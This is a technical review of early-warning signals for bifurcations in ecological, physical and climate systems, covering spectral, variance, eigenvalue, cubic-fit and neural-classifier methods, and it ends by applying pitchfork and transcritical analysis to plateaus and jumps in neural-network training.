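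Bury and colleagues also tested how well each signal separated runs heading for a bifurcation from runs under constant conditions, using a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Before the fold, the spectral peak scored 0.83 and the variance only 0.53. Before the flip, the scores were 0.98 and 0.96. Lag-1 autocorrelation scored highest, but only because the researchers knew in advance whether to look for a rise or a fall.

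The variance failed before the fold because the noise in this model weakens as the population shrinks. This affects the peak less. With noise of strength g at the equilibrium, the variance is g²/(2k) and the peak is g²/(2πk²), so a falling k raises the peak more than the variance. In the pasture where animals eat a fixed fraction c of the plants, with random variation σ in plant growth, the variance falls over the last third of the way to extinction. The peak, about 16σ²c², rises all the way, but it reaches only 16σ² at the bifurcation instead of growing without limit.

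Bury and colleagues ran a test on living organisms, using records of rotifers and algae from an experiment by Fussmann and colleagues that has one Hopf bifurcation at a low dilution rate and another at a high one. Eleven of the 14 records were long enough to use. The Hopf curve had the dominant weight near both bifurcations, and the spectral peak rose towards them, though unevenly at the lower one. Autocorrelation at intervals of 1, 2 and 10 gave no clear signal. At a dilution rate of 0.04 per day, where the populations were still steady, the spectrum already had a peak at a period of about 19 days, close to the period of the later cycles.

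This is good evidence that the method can recognise a Hopf bifurcation in real data, but weaker evidence that it can tell bifurcations apart in the field. Every living culture in the test had the same type of bifurcation, and the experimenters held conditions constant in each.

*Noise-Induced Precursors of State Transitions* (Negahbani, Steyn-Ross and colleagues, 2015) fills part of this gap with a model that has both a fold and a Hopf bifurcation. It simulates a strip of brain tissue in which some cells excite their neighbours and others inhibit them. Changing the external input leads to the fold at about 1.79 millivolts and the Hopf bifurcation at about 2.20. The variance grew before both. The autocorrelation decayed more and more slowly before the fold, but before the Hopf bifurcation it oscillated between positive and negative values about 46 times per second.

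### Noise that has its own rhythm or memory

A spectral peak does not prove that a Hopf bifurcation is near. Bury and colleagues expect that environmental noise with a characteristic frequency would add its own peak, so a yearly peak in a lake's record may come from the seasons. An observer has to check that the peak grows and narrows.

Other kinds of memory in the noise affect the warning signs less before a Hopf bifurcation than before the other bifurcations. Bernuzzi, Blessing Neamţu and Rudik (2026), in *Impact of spinning on the early-warning signs in non-Markovian stochastic systems*, analysed three kinds of noise in which pushes tend to continue in one direction or to reverse. A number H between 0 and 1 describes this tendency, and H = 0.5 means that the pushes are independent. Before a non-oscillatory bifurcation, the variance grows as 1/k^(2H) for two of the three kinds, so a tenfold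 drop in the recovery rate k raises it fourfold if H = 0.3 and fortyfold if H = 0.8. For the third kind, the variance stays bounded. Before a Hopf bifurcation, the variance grows as 1/m and the spectral peak as 1/m² for all three kinds.

The rotation explains the difference. A system near a fold responds mainly to the slowest part of the noise, which memory in the noise can make very strong or very weak. A system near a Hopf bifurcation responds to noise at frequencies close to w. This fits the simulations by Dutta and colleagues, in which variance rose consistently before the Hopf bifurcation even though bad periods tended to persist.

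### Quasi-cycles

Ecologists use the term "quasi-cycles" for noise-driven oscillations around a stable equilibrium. According to *Beyond Diagonal Noise* (2026), McKane and Newman (2005) clarified how they arise. In a finite population, the random timing of births and deaths is itself a source of noise, and the predator–prey system amplifies the part of that noise near its natural frequency. Populations can therefore rise and fall indefinitely without a limit cycle.

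A disturbance swings w/(2πm) times before it fades to 37% of its initial size. In the Rosenzweig–MacArthur example with a resource ceiling of 0.25, just below the Hopf bifurcation at 0.267, this number is about 1.7. The quasi-cycles there would stay regular for a few swings, and those in a system ten times closer to its bifurcation would stay regular for ten times as long.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Quasi-Cycles*, ask how the details of the noise affect this precursor. They compare two versions of the Rosenzweig–MacArthur model with the same average behaviour. In one, a single event removes a prey animal and may add a predator, so the random changes in the two populations have a negative correlation. In the other, prey deaths and predator births happen independently. Wang and colleagues calculate the spectra from

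S(f) = (J − ifI)⁻¹ D (Jᵀ + ifI)⁻¹,

where the matrix J describes how the populations respond to small deviations, D describes the noise and I is the identity matrix. As the Hopf bifurcation approaches, the first and last factors produce a growing, narrowing peak.

They report that the version with linked events shows clear quasi-cycles, while the other looks muted and could hide the warning. Their formula does not support so large a difference. In this model a predator's growth rate depends on the prey but not on the number of predators, so one entry of J is zero at the equilibrium. The correlation between the two noises therefore cancels out of the prey spectrum, and its effect on the predator spectrum becomes negligible near the bifurcation. Linking the events matters for describing the two populations jointly, but an observer looking for a growing spectral peak in the prey can ignore it.

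### Estimating several eigenvalues at once

If records of several variables exist, an observer can estimate the eigenvalues directly. Hobden, Ritchie and Ashwin (2026), in *Early warnings of critical transitions through vector autoregression*, fit the equation

X(next) = c + AX + noise,

where X is a list of the measured variables, c a list of constants and A a matrix. Lag-1 autocorrelation relates each variable only to its own previous value, while A also includes the influence of the others. For a short interval Δt between measurements, (A − I)/Δt approximates the matrix J, and its eigenvalues are the estimates. A complex pair whose real part approaches zero indicates a Hopf bifurcation, and a single real eigenvalue that does so indicates one of the other types.

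Hobden and colleagues tested this on simulations with two variables. Before a fold, the estimated leading eigenvalue rose towards zero, as expected. Lag-1 autocorrelation showed a similar trend in one variable but not a useful one in the other. Fitting both variables jointly avoided the need to choose between them.

Before a subcritical Hopf bifurcation, the fit usually found two eigenvalues with the same real part. Early in the run, it missed the oscillation and returned two separate real values. The decay rate m was then 2.25 and the angular frequency w only 0.3, so a disturbance shrank to 37% of its initial size in less than eight degrees of a cycle. Longer windows and more frequent measurements helped.

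The method proved most useful for a singular Hopf bifurcation, which can occur when one variable reacts much faster than the other. Their example is

0.01x′ = y − x²(1 + x), y′ = λ − x,

where λ falls from 0.4 by 0.005 per unit of time. The bifurcation is at λ = 0. The equations give these eigenvalues:

| Time | λ | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | −0.79 and −127 |
| 40 | 0.20 | −2.0 and −50 |
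| 60 | 0.10 | −5.8 and −17 |
| 70 | 0.05 | −5.4 ± 8.4i |
| 80 | 0 | ±10i |

The recovery rate rises more than twelvefold, to 10, during the first 62 time units and falls to zero only in the last 18. The general argument that it must decline to zero before a bifurcation therefore still holds. In Hobden and colleagues' simulation, the estimated leading eigenvalue and the autocorrelation of y both wrongly suggested that the system was becoming more stable, while the second eigenvalue moved steadily towards zero from the start. Hobden and colleagues propose extrapolating the second eigenvalue to estimate when the system will tip, and expect the estimate to be too early. A straight line through its values at times 0 and 40 does reach zero too early, at about 66 instead of 80.

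This approach needs more data than estimating the spectrum does. With two variables, A has four entries to estimate instead of one, and errors in each entry affect the eigenvalues. Hobden and colleagues tested it only on simulations with weak, steady noise, and they expect short or sparse records to remain a serious obstacle.

### Gentle and abrupt Hopf bifurcations look the same

In the normal form r′ = yr + lr³, the sign of l determines whether small cycles grow smoothly or the system jumps, but none of the formulas for the variance, autocorrelation, spectrum or eigenvalues contains l. Bury and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish a supercritical Hopf bifurcation from a subcritical one, or a fold from a transcritical or pitchfork bifurcation. *Early warning of critical transitions* (2026) points out that making these distinctions requires the nonlinear terms. Whether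 a Hopf bifurcation is supercritical or subcritical matters less when it is singular, because the system then moves rapidly to a large cycle in either case.

Oscillations that begin gradually may still jump to a much larger amplitude later. In the burner that Radhakrishnan and colleagues studied, small oscillations grew gradually at first, then suddenly became about five times larger when the mixture became slightly richer still. Their frequency stayed close to 220 cycles per second. The lag-1 autocorrelation had already levelled off near 1 when the small oscillations set in, and it gave no warning of the jump.

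## Telling a gradual change from a jump before it happens

A spectrum can reveal that a Hopf bifurcation is approaching, but like variance and autocorrelation it reflects only the linear term of the equation. The nonlinear term determines whether the change will be gradual or sudden, and it also affects how fast deviations shrink before the bifurcation. In the pitchfork equation u′ = μu + su³, with μ below zero, a deviation u shrinks at the relative rate |μ| − su². At μ = −1, a very small deviation recovers at a rate of 1 whatever the sign of s. A deviation of 0.3 recovers at a rate of 1.09 if s = −1, the supercritical case, and 0.91 if s = +1, the subcritical case. An observer therefore has to compare how fast large and small deviations shrink, but large ones are rare.

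This comparison cannot distinguish a fold from a transcritical bifurcation, because their normal forms fluctuate identically while the control parameter is constant. To tell them apart, an observer has to track how the recovery rate changes as the control parameter changes.

### Fitting the cubic term

In *Early warning of critical transitions* (October 2026), Sanders, Kuehn, Hilder and Bastiaansen tested a way to estimate the sign of s from a noisy record. They subtract the equilibrium from the record and divide the result into windows in which conditions hardly change. Within each window, they estimate u′ from the differences between successive measurements, then fit μu + su³ to these estimates by least squares to find μ and s. If μ rises towards zero, it warns of a bifurcation. A negative s indicates a gradual change and a positive s a jump.

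Their simulations use units in which the noise has strength 1 and s is either −1 or +1. In the subcritical case, the unstable states then lie about 1.4|μ| standard deviations from the equilibrium, according to the linear formula for the variance. At a distance of |μ| = 10 from the bifurcation, that is 14 standard deviations.

The researchers simulated both types at 50 values of μ between −100 and −0.1, with 100 runs for each combination and observation times from 1 to 5,000. They scored how well the fitted s separates the two types, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

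With an observation time of 5,000, the score was about 0.6 at |μ| = 100 and came close to 1 around |μ| = 10. With times of 100 to 500, it could approach 1 only near the point where noise often pushes subcritical systems out early. Times of 10 to 50 gave weaker separation, and with shorter times the score stayed below about 0.7 over most of the range.

At the shortest time, 1, the score fell to about 0.42 near the bifurcation, which is worse than guessing. The fitted s was strongly negative for both types, probably because the largest deviation in a short record always has smaller ones around it, so the return from that peak looks like a strong restoring force. An observer who reads only the sign of s from a short record would expect a gradual change in either case.

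The dependence on distance and time follows from the theory of least squares. If the fluctuations have variance v and a normal distribution, the part of u³ that a straight line in u cannot explain has variance 15v³ − 9v³ = 6v³. With noise of strength 1 and an observation time τ, the variance of the fitted s is 1/(6v³τ). Substituting v = 1/(2|μ|) gives

standard deviation of the fitted s ≈ √(4|μ|³/(3τ)).

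At |μ| = 10 and τ = 5,000 this is about 0.5. The two true values of s differ by 2, so the estimates hardly overlap and the score should be about 0.997, which agrees with the simulations.

At |μ| = 100 the formula gives a score of 0.53, less than the 0.6 that Sanders and colleagues found. The difference comes from their time step of 0.01. At this distance a single step removes the whole deviation, which makes the simulated variance twice as large as it should be. With the doubled variance the formula gives 0.60. The faint signal at the largest distances is therefore mostly an artefact, but the result at |μ| = 10 is sound.

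### Why waiting for a clearer answer is risky

According to the formula, the observation time needed for a given accuracy is proportional to |μ|³, so halving the distance to the bifurcation makes the necessary record eight times shorter. But the subcritical system also becomes more likely to jump early. Sanders and colleagues approximate the mean time until noise carries it to one of the unstable states as

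0.6 × π/(√2|μ|) × exp(μ²/2).

This time shrinks much faster than |μ|³. The table compares it with the record length needed for the fitted s to have the correct sign in about 98% of cases.

| Distance to bifurcation | Unstable states, in standard deviations | Observation time needed | Mean time to reach an unstable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 5,300 | 7 × 10²⁰ |
| 5 | 7.1 | 670 | 70,000 |
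| 4 | 5.7 | 340 | 1,000 |
| 3.5 | 4.9 | 230 | 170 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 140 | 40 |

The figures are rough close to the bifurcation, where the fluctuations are no longer normally distributed, but they still show that around |μ| = 3.6 a typical subcritical system reaches an unstable state before it has produced enough data to be identified as subcritical. In the simulations, the curve for the longest observation time stops near |μ| = 3.5 because too few runs lasted that long.

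The necessary records are long for ecology. At |μ| = 4, an observation time of 340 equals about 1,400 recovery times, where one recovery time is how long a small disturbance takes to shrink to 37% of its original size. For a lake with a recovery time of one month, that means more than a century of observations under nearly constant conditions. By comparison, the 46 yeast cultures that Dai and colleagues followed for five days provided roughly 30 to 120 recovery times at each dilution factor.

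Stronger noise involves the same trade-off. Doubling the noise strength makes the necessary record 16 times shorter in real time, because larger fluctuations reach values where the cubic term matters, but it also halves the number of standard deviations between the equilibrium and the unstable states. Deliberately disturbing a system to test whether it will jump may therefore make it do so.

The scores include only runs that had not escaped by the end of the observation time, and only settings where at least 10% of runs lasted that long. An observer can likewise analyse only a system that has not yet jumped, but the scores don't show how many systems jumped before anyone could have classified them. They also ignore how long a system has lasted, which can help classify it. At |μ| = 2, a subcritical system reaches an unstable state after about 5 time units on average, so one that has lasted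 for hundreds of units at this distance is almost certainly supercritical, whatever the fit gives.

### What measurements across space add

Many systems extend over an area and may be measurable in many places at once. Sanders and colleagues tested this case with the Swift–Hohenberg equation, introduced as a model of convection in a heated fluid. In this equation, a uniform state becomes unstable and gives way to a regular pattern with a particular wavelength. The cubic term again determines whether the pattern grows smoothly from zero or appears abruptly.

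In their units the equation is

u′ = μu − γ(1 + ∂²/∂x²)²u + su³ + noise.

The γ term damps waves whose length differs from the critical wavelength. The fit now includes u, u³ and the spatial derivatives of u, and uses data from every point and time in the window. The simulated strip was ten critical wavelengths long and had 100 measuring points.

High scores now required much shorter observation times than in the pitchfork model. The reason is clearest at γ = 0, where the places do not influence each other. The strip then amounts to 100 separate pitchfork systems, so a short observation yields 100 records at once. As γ increases, fewer wavelengths fluctuate strongly, the places become more alike, and the score generally falls. A longer strip, which holds more critical wavelengths, raised the score even though the number of measuring points stayed the same.

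Having more places also raises the risk of a jump, because a large enough fluctuation in any of them can start one. With observation times of 2 and 5, too few subcritical runs were left to analyse in the spatial model at a greater distance from the bifurcation than in the model without space. With times of 10 and 20, this happened at similar distances in both models. Higher values of γ reduced both the number of early jumps and the score.

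In all these tests, the researchers knew the position of the equilibrium and the form of the equation, which they would not know with field data, and had to estimate only the coefficients. They acknowledge that a real system may need more candidate terms, and that the record must then contain enough information to choose between them.

### Can the exponents 1/2 and 1 be told apart?

With constant noise, variance grows as d^(−1/2) before a fold and as d^(−1) before the other three types, where d is the distance to the bifurcation. An observer who could measure an exponent of −1/2 would recognise a fold and expect a jump. An exponent of −1 would be less informative, because it fits both supercritical pitchfork and Hopf bifurcations, where the change is gradual, and subcritical ones, where the system jumps.

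Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, fits this growth directly. With u now as the control parameter and V as the variance, the curve is

V = a(u_c − u)^(−γ) + b,

where u_c is the predicted bifurcation point and γ the exponent. The method refits the curve after each new value of u and compares it with a straight line. It raises an alarm when the curve fits clearly better, after a penalty for its extra parameters, at three successive values.

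Masuda ran 100 simulations of each system, with at most 50 values of u and 100 measurements at each. The method detected 99% of approaching folds in the pasture model with a high ceiling on growth, 96% of transcritical bifurcations in the pasture model where animals eat a fixed fraction of the vegetation, and all Hopf bifurcations in the Rosenzweig–MacArthur model. It raised no alarm in the pasture model with a ceiling of 2, which has no bifurcation, or in a system whose noise grew stronger at a steady rate. This improves on looking for any rise in variance, which produces false alarms in both cases.

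The predicted position was less reliable. For the fold at 2.604, the predictions averaged 2.548 with a standard deviation of 0.085. For the Hopf bifurcation at 2.6, they averaged 2.379, clearly too early. The fitted exponent was even less reliable. One simulation of a fold gave 0.573, close to the correct 0.5, but Masuda called the estimates "highly variable" and did not use them to classify bifurcations.

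The exponent and the bifurcation point are hard to fit at the same time because an error in one can compensate for an error in the other. The next table compares the variance before a fold at u = 1 with the variance before a transcritical bifurcation at u = 1.45, with both variances set to 1 at the start.

| Control parameter u | Variance, fold at 1 | Variance, transcritical at 1.45 |
|---|---|---|
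| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.12 | 1.16 |
| 0.4 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| 0.6 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| 0.8 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 0.9 | 3.16 | 2.65 |
| 0.95 | 4.47 | 2.91 |

The two curves differ by at most about 8% over the first 80% of the way to the fold. A variance estimated from 100 independent measurements has a typical error of 14%, and the error grows when successive measurements are correlated, as they are near a bifurcation. Even 40 such estimates would not separate the curves reliably. The curves differ clearly only in the last tenth of the approach to the fold, where noise may already have triggered the jump. Before then, an observer cannot tell whether the system will collapse at 1 or last until 1.45.

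The exponent also depends on how the control parameter moves. Observers often know only the date of each measurement and have to assume that conditions changed at a constant speed. If the change slows so that the remaining distance shrinks as the square of the remaining time, the variance before a fold grows as the remaining time to the power −1, and the fold looks like one of the other types. Masuda tested detection with unevenly spaced values of u that the method treated as even, and the method still found 93% of folds. When the noise was also correlated over time, the detection rate was 99%, but the standard deviation of the predicted positions exceeded the true value.

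The difference between the exponents is useful in a laboratory where researchers control the parameter, know its value and can repeat each measurement many times, but it currently offers little help with a single field record.

### Influence between two variables

Another proposal uses the relationship between variables instead of the fluctuations of one. The rate of information transfer measures how much one variable changes the uncertainty about another per unit of time. *Information transfer as a new indicator of Approaching local bifurcations* (Vannitsem, Pires and Liang, 2026) calculates it for pairs of variables in systems approaching fold, pitchfork and Hopf bifurcations.

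According to their weak-noise formulas, the transfer to the other variable from the one about to jump grows without limit as the system approaches the fold, while the transfer in the opposite direction levels off. Transfer in both directions changes before the pitchfork and Hopf bifurcations but remains finite at the bifurcation. The researchers present these patterns as distinct signatures of the three types.

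Vannitsem and colleagues' formulas make the contrast less clear than it sounds. With d for the distance to the bifurcation and D for the noise intensity, weak noise gives a transfer of about D/d in one direction and D/(2d²) in the other before the pitchfork, and 2D²/d³ in both directions before the Hopf bifurcation. Before the fold, the formula implies growth in proportion to 1/√d, the slowest of the three. Very close to the pitchfork and Hopf bifurcations, the weak-noise formulas stop working, and the transfer remains finite because the cubic term limits the fluctuations. At a fold, the system would escape over the shrinking barrier, and they advise caution in interpreting their formula there.

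They also examined only supercritical pitchfork and Hopf bifurcations in these idealised systems, so the results do not show whether information transfer can distinguish a gradual bifurcation from an abrupt one of the same type.

The calculation needs a great deal of data. For the idealised fold, the simulations ran for 20 million time units at each value of the control parameter and were repeated ten times. Further tests used three simple climate models with two variables each: the Atlantic overturning circulation (a fold), wind-driven ocean gyres (a pitchfork) and El Niño (a Hopf bifurcation). The transfer changed before all three bifurcations, but when the overturning model approached its fold from the other side, the sharp change appeared only very close to it. A simpler estimate that assumes linear relationships is easier to apply to ordinary records, but it often gave the wrong size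 or sign, and it gave no warning before the bifurcation in the gyre model.

### Classifiers trained on simulated bifurcations

A neural network can detect several of these clues at once without anyone specifying them. Training one takes many examples, and there are no records of thousands of lake collapses, so researchers train the network on simulations and then apply it to a system outside the training data. *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points* (2021) introduced a classifier of this kind that predicts some qualitative features of the state beyond the bifurcation, and reports fewer false alarms than with the usual indicators. To create the training data, a program searched randomly generated equations for bifurcations and labelled them by type.

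In *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning*, Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues (2023) trained a later classifier for systems that change in steps, such as from one insect generation or heartbeat to the next. It covers the fold, transcritical, pitchfork, flip and Neimark–Sacker bifurcations, the last being the stepwise counterpart of the Hopf. They generated 10,000 models of each type by adding random higher-order terms and noise to the normal form. For each model they simulated one run that approached the bifurcation and one with constant conditions. The network receives up to 500 successive values and returns a probability for each type and for no bifurcation.

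One version of the classifier was trained on stretches from the middle of each record, and another on stretches that ended at the bifurcation. Both were scored with a measure that reaches 1 only if the classifier misses nothing and raises no false alarms. The first version scored 0.66 at identifying the type of bifurcation, and the second scored 0.85. When they only had to detect whether any bifurcation lay ahead, the scores rose to 0.79 and 0.97. Identifying the type is therefore harder than detecting a bifurcation, but it gets easier closer to the bifurcation.

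The classifier recognised flip, Neimark–Sacker and fold bifurcations well, but often confused the transcritical with the pitchfork. Their normal forms have the same linear term and differ only in whether the next term is quadratic or cubic. In 5,000 simulations of each of five models from physiology, economics and ecology that were not used in its training, the classifier detected approaching bifurcations better than variance or autocorrelation did. It still gave the transcritical and pitchfork roughly equal probabilities.

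The labels do not always indicate whether a jump is coming. When Bury and colleagues generated the pitchfork, flip and Neimark–Sacker models, they chose the sign of the cubic term at random and gave the supercritical and subcritical versions the same label. We therefore cannot tell from a "pitchfork" label, even a confident and correct one, whether the system will change gradually or jump. Among the five labels, only the fold definitely indicates a loss of the nearby stable state.

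In every simulated run that approached a bifurcation, in both training and testing, the control parameter moved at a constant speed, which it may not do in natural systems. The fold's square-root slowdown is a natural clue for a network when the speed is constant, but a change of speed can alter the slowdown, as it does the fitted exponent. The researchers varied the speed between runs but not within them, and found that classification usually improved when the approach was slower.

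In *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions*, Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues (2022) trained networks to distinguish catastrophic from non-catastrophic transitions. In *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, Zhuge, Li and Chen (2025) designed a network to predict when a transition will happen. They argue that the widely used methods based on bifurcation theory are not accurate enough for this and cannot handle irregularly spaced measurements.

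### What real records have shown

The cubic fit, the variance fit and the information-transfer method have so far been tested only on simulated data. Masuda attributes this choice to the limited experimental evidence that variance actually diverges near a tipping point. Studies that used variance successfully measured it at few values of the control parameter or relied on a sustained rise.

Bury and colleagues applied their classifier to small, spontaneously beating clusters of embryonic chick heart cells. After treatment with a drug that blocks potassium channels, the intervals between beats in some clusters began to alternate between long and short, which is a flip bifurcation. The researchers tested the classifier on 23 records that led to this change and 23 comparison segments from records that did not. It detected the approaching change slightly better than variance did. It identified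 the correct type of bifurcation in 16 of the 23 cases and predicted a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation in the other seven.

This is a fair test, with comparison records and a bifurcation type that researchers can verify, but it concerns oscillations, the easiest feature to recognise. All 23 bifurcations were of the same type, and the correct label covers both gradual and abrupt flips. The researchers also had to know beforehand that heartbeats suit a model that moves in steps, because the classifier does not cover systems that change continuously.

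Bury and colleagues report that their 2021 classifier succeeded on real transitions in thermoacoustic, climate and geological records. Deb and colleagues report that their network reliably predicted observed transitions ranging from rapid climate change to the collapse of populations. These results show that training on simulations can carry over to real data. They are weaker evidence that the classifiers identify the type of transition correctly, because a prediction of "fold" is hard to check when an ancient climate changed only once and nobody could reverse the conditions to look for hysteresis. Testing on records known for their sudden shifts also raises the selection problem that Boettiger and Hastings described, since a classifier that called every such record catastrophic would appear to do well.

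The shift of the West African monsoon avoids part of this problem because it happens every year. In early July, the belt of heaviest rain moves abruptly north from the Guinean coast. Dylewsky, Anand and Bauch (2024), in *Early Warning Signals for Bifurcations Embedded in High Dimensions*, used this shift to study bifurcations that involve only a few directions of change in a system with a vast number of variables. They ran a classifier separately at each location on a map because measurements taken in the wrong place may show no warning.

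The classifier was first tested on a simulated fluid flowing past a cylinder. The wake is steady at low speed and sheds a regular series of eddies at higher speed, a change that behaves like a Hopf bifurcation. The classifier gave high probabilities of a Hopf bifurcation in the tapering wake where theory predicts the oscillation. It also raised false alarms at scattered points in a turbulent channel flow with no transition ahead. Averaging the probabilities over areas about the size of the cylinder, or half the channel's width, removed these false alarms and raised the score for separating the two flows from 0.84 to 1. Knowing the likely size of the unstable region can therefore make detection much more reliable.

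For the monsoon, they used daily winds from 1940 to 2022. The probability of a transition rose in the weeks before the shift, most strongly over the eastern Atlantic and off the Guinean coast, where Cook had earlier found signs of an atmospheric instability. The agreement in location is encouraging. But the shift comes every summer, so false alarms can't be tested for in years without one, and ordinary seasonal changes in the winds could contribute to the rise.

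The classifier assigned by far the highest probability to a fold. In the mechanism Cook proposed, the force that returns displaced air to its place weakens to zero and then reverses, which is neither a fold nor any other type in the training data. Dylewsky and colleagues say another description of the monsoon might contain a fold, but they call this speculative and use the classifier only to detect that a transition is coming. They describe telling abrupt changes from gradual ones as an open problem and say their results do not improve on existing methods.

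## The view that training jumps are pitchfork or transcritical transitions

The designers of a neural network know the equations it follows in training, and they can restart it under slightly different conditions as often as they like, which nobody can do with a lake or a monsoon. A network turns inputs into outputs using adjustable numbers called weights, and the loss measures how wrong those outputs are. Gradient descent reduces the loss by repeatedly changing the weights a little in the direction that lowers it fastest. When the steps are small, this amounts to a differential equation for the weights, so bifurcation theory applies directly.

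During training, the loss sometimes stays almost level for a long time and then drops suddenly. Some researchers explain these jumps as smooth branching, as in a supercritical pitchfork or the transcritical bifurcation in a population model. On this view, the new solution grows continuously out of the old one, and the change looks abrupt only because the early growth is too small to notice.

### A network with two weights

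The smallest example multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, and should learn to multiply it by c. Its loss is

½(c − ab)² + ½g(a² + b²),

where the second term is weight decay, which pulls both weights towards zero with strength g. Gradient descent gives

a′ = b(c − ab) − ga, b′ = a(c − ab) − gb.

Weights that start equal stay equal. Writing u for both,

u′ = u(c − g − u²).

This is a supercritical pitchfork with c − g as the control parameter. When g exceeds c, the weights shrink to zero and the network learns nothing. Zero becomes unstable when c exceeds g, and the weights settle at √(c − g) or −√(c − g). The symmetry is exact, unlike in a real column, because reversing the sign of both weights leaves the product and the loss unchanged.

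The network's output depends only on the product p = u², which obeys

p′ = 2uu′ = 2p(c − g − p).

This is the transcritical normal form apart from the factor of 2, so "pitchfork" and "transcritical" describe the same transition in different variables. Like a population, u² cannot be negative, so the learned product grows continuously from zero.

### Jumps across runs

Suppose someone trains many of these networks until each settles, giving each its own value of c − g and all of them a starting product of one millionth.

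| c − g | Final product | Recovery rate of the product | Time to reach half the final product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 6.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 58 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 460 |
| −0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | Never |

Across these runs, a true bifurcation occurs at c − g = 0, with critical slowing down on both sides. Because the experimenter sets c − g, extrapolating the recovery rate to zero gives a nearly ideal warning.

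The change can still look abrupt if the runs being compared stop too early. After 100 units of time, the product is 0.003 at c − g = 0.04 and 0.066 at c − g = 0.07. This is a 24-fold difference, but the final values differ by less than a factor of two.

Ziyin and Ueda (2022) proved in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* that a continuous transition of this kind occurs in linear networks with one hidden layer. A hidden layer is a set of intermediate values between input and output, and the two-weight network has one. The transition occurs when weight decay equals the strength of the correlation between input and target, which is c in the example. In their simulation, the threshold was near 0.45, and the weights grew as the square root of the distance from it.

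*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) extended this to networks with many inputs and outputs. Each independent pattern in the data has its own strength, and the network learns a pattern only when weight decay is below that strength. In the paper's example the strengths are 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3, so lowering the weight decay produces three bifurcations, starting with the strongest pattern. Exactly at a threshold, the corresponding weight shrinks as 1/√t, which is slower than exponential, as at a pitchfork. The exact thresholds require the correlations among the inputs to line up with those between inputs and outputs, but earlier simulations without this condition showed the same behaviour.

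The two-weight result is hard to generalise mainly because most networks in use are deep. Ziyin and Ueda, like Ladewig and colleagues, find that in networks with more than one hidden layer, weight decay produces a discontinuous transition instead of a gentle pitchfork.

### Jumps within one run

Reports of sudden learning often concern a single run, in which c and g do not change. With c − g = 1 and a starting product of one millionth, the solution is

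p = 1/(1 + 999,999e^(−2t)).

The product reaches half its final value at about t = 6.9, and the rise from 10% to 90% takes about 2.2 time units. Nothing crosses a threshold during this run, because the zero state is unstable from the start. When both weights can vary, the zero state is a saddle, where a disturbance that keeps the weights equal grows at the rate c − g and a difference between them decays at the rate c + g. The plateau is long because the network starts very close to the saddle, with a tiny product. Near a bifurcation, the plateau would be long because an eigenvalue is close to zero.

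This solution comes from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, who studied linear networks without weight decay. They found that a network learns each pattern in a time roughly inversely proportional to the pattern's strength. For patterns of strength 1, 0.5 and 0.25 that all start at one millionth, the formula gives halfway points of 6.9, 13.1 and 24.9, so the loss falls in steps. In simulations, the formula was a good approximation for linear networks and for a nonlinear one, although they thought the nonlinear result probably depended on the task.

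Within a run, the warning comes from the product's growth rather than from critical slowing down. The product grows about 7.4-fold per unit of time during the plateau, so anyone who can measure it on a logarithmic scale can predict when the jump will happen. Misjudging the final product by a factor of two shifts the predicted time by only 0.35 units. In a large network, however, the product corresponds to the strength of a pattern that researchers may not have identified yet. The loss is a poor substitute because, in a network without weight decay, the prediction error has fallen by only 0.2% at t = 3.45, halfway to the jump.

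The usual statistics can be misleading here. Between runs with slightly different starting weights, the variance grows about 55-fold per unit of time during the plateau, because small differences grow along with the product. This rise precedes the jump, but it comes from a state that is already unstable. The curvature of the loss at the network's current weights also changes sign at about t = 6.6, when the product passes one third. This is not a bifurcation either, because the network is not at an equilibrium then.

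How predictable the escape is depends on how many layers start with small weights. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) derives the length of the first plateau for networks with smooth nonlinear units. If the first r layers start with weights of a small size ε and the other layers start at ordinary size, the escape time does not depend on ε for r = 1, grows as log(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows as 1/ε^(r−2) for r = 3 or more. The total number of layers affects only the constants.

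A network with three equal weights, no weight decay and a target of 1 shows what this means for prediction. It follows

u′ = u²(1 − u³),

and from u = 0.001 it reaches half the target at about t = 1,000, compared with 6.9 for two weights of the same starting size. By t = 500 the product u³ has grown only eightfold. An observer who assumed that it would keep growing exponentially at its current rate would expect the jump at about t = 3,500, far too late.

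Training does not always produce a staircase of separate jumps. Rawal and DeWeese found that, if the network has a single output, all the features of the target leave the first plateau together in fixed proportions. The jumps also depend on the optimiser, as well as on the data and the network. Spectral gradient descent is an idealised form of the optimiser Muon that makes equally large changes in all the directions in which a layer's weights need to move. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), a linear network trained this way avoids the saddles and learns all its patterns at the same time. In the two-weight network, each weight would grow at a constant speed, and the long exponential plateau would disappear.

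Researchers have not settled how far the saddle account extends to larger networks. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks with specific training data, but says it is still an open problem to describe how deeper networks move from saddle to saddle throughout training.

### A pitchfork in a network's internal activity

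Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, looks for a pitchfork in larger networks by attaching a probe to their internal activity, the list of numbers a network computes for each input. The probe does not affect the network. It models the activity as K round clusters of equal width and learns their centres and precision β, one divided by the squared width.

When β is low, the clusters are so wide that the best position for all the centres is the middle of the cloud. Yang calculates the curvature of the probe's loss when the centres move apart in a direction where the activity has variance σ²:

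(β/K)(1 − βσ²).

This first reaches zero in the direction with the largest variance, at a critical precision β_c equal to one divided by that variance. Above β_c, the centres separate. If ε measures their separation, the proposed equation is

ε′ = (β − β_c)ε − αε³ + noise,

with α positive, which is a supercritical pitchfork. The control parameter is the ratio β/β_c, and both parts of it can change during training as the probe sharpens and the network spreads out its activity. Yang proves that the ratio must pass 1 at some point, but the proof assumes that it starts below 1 and ends above 1.

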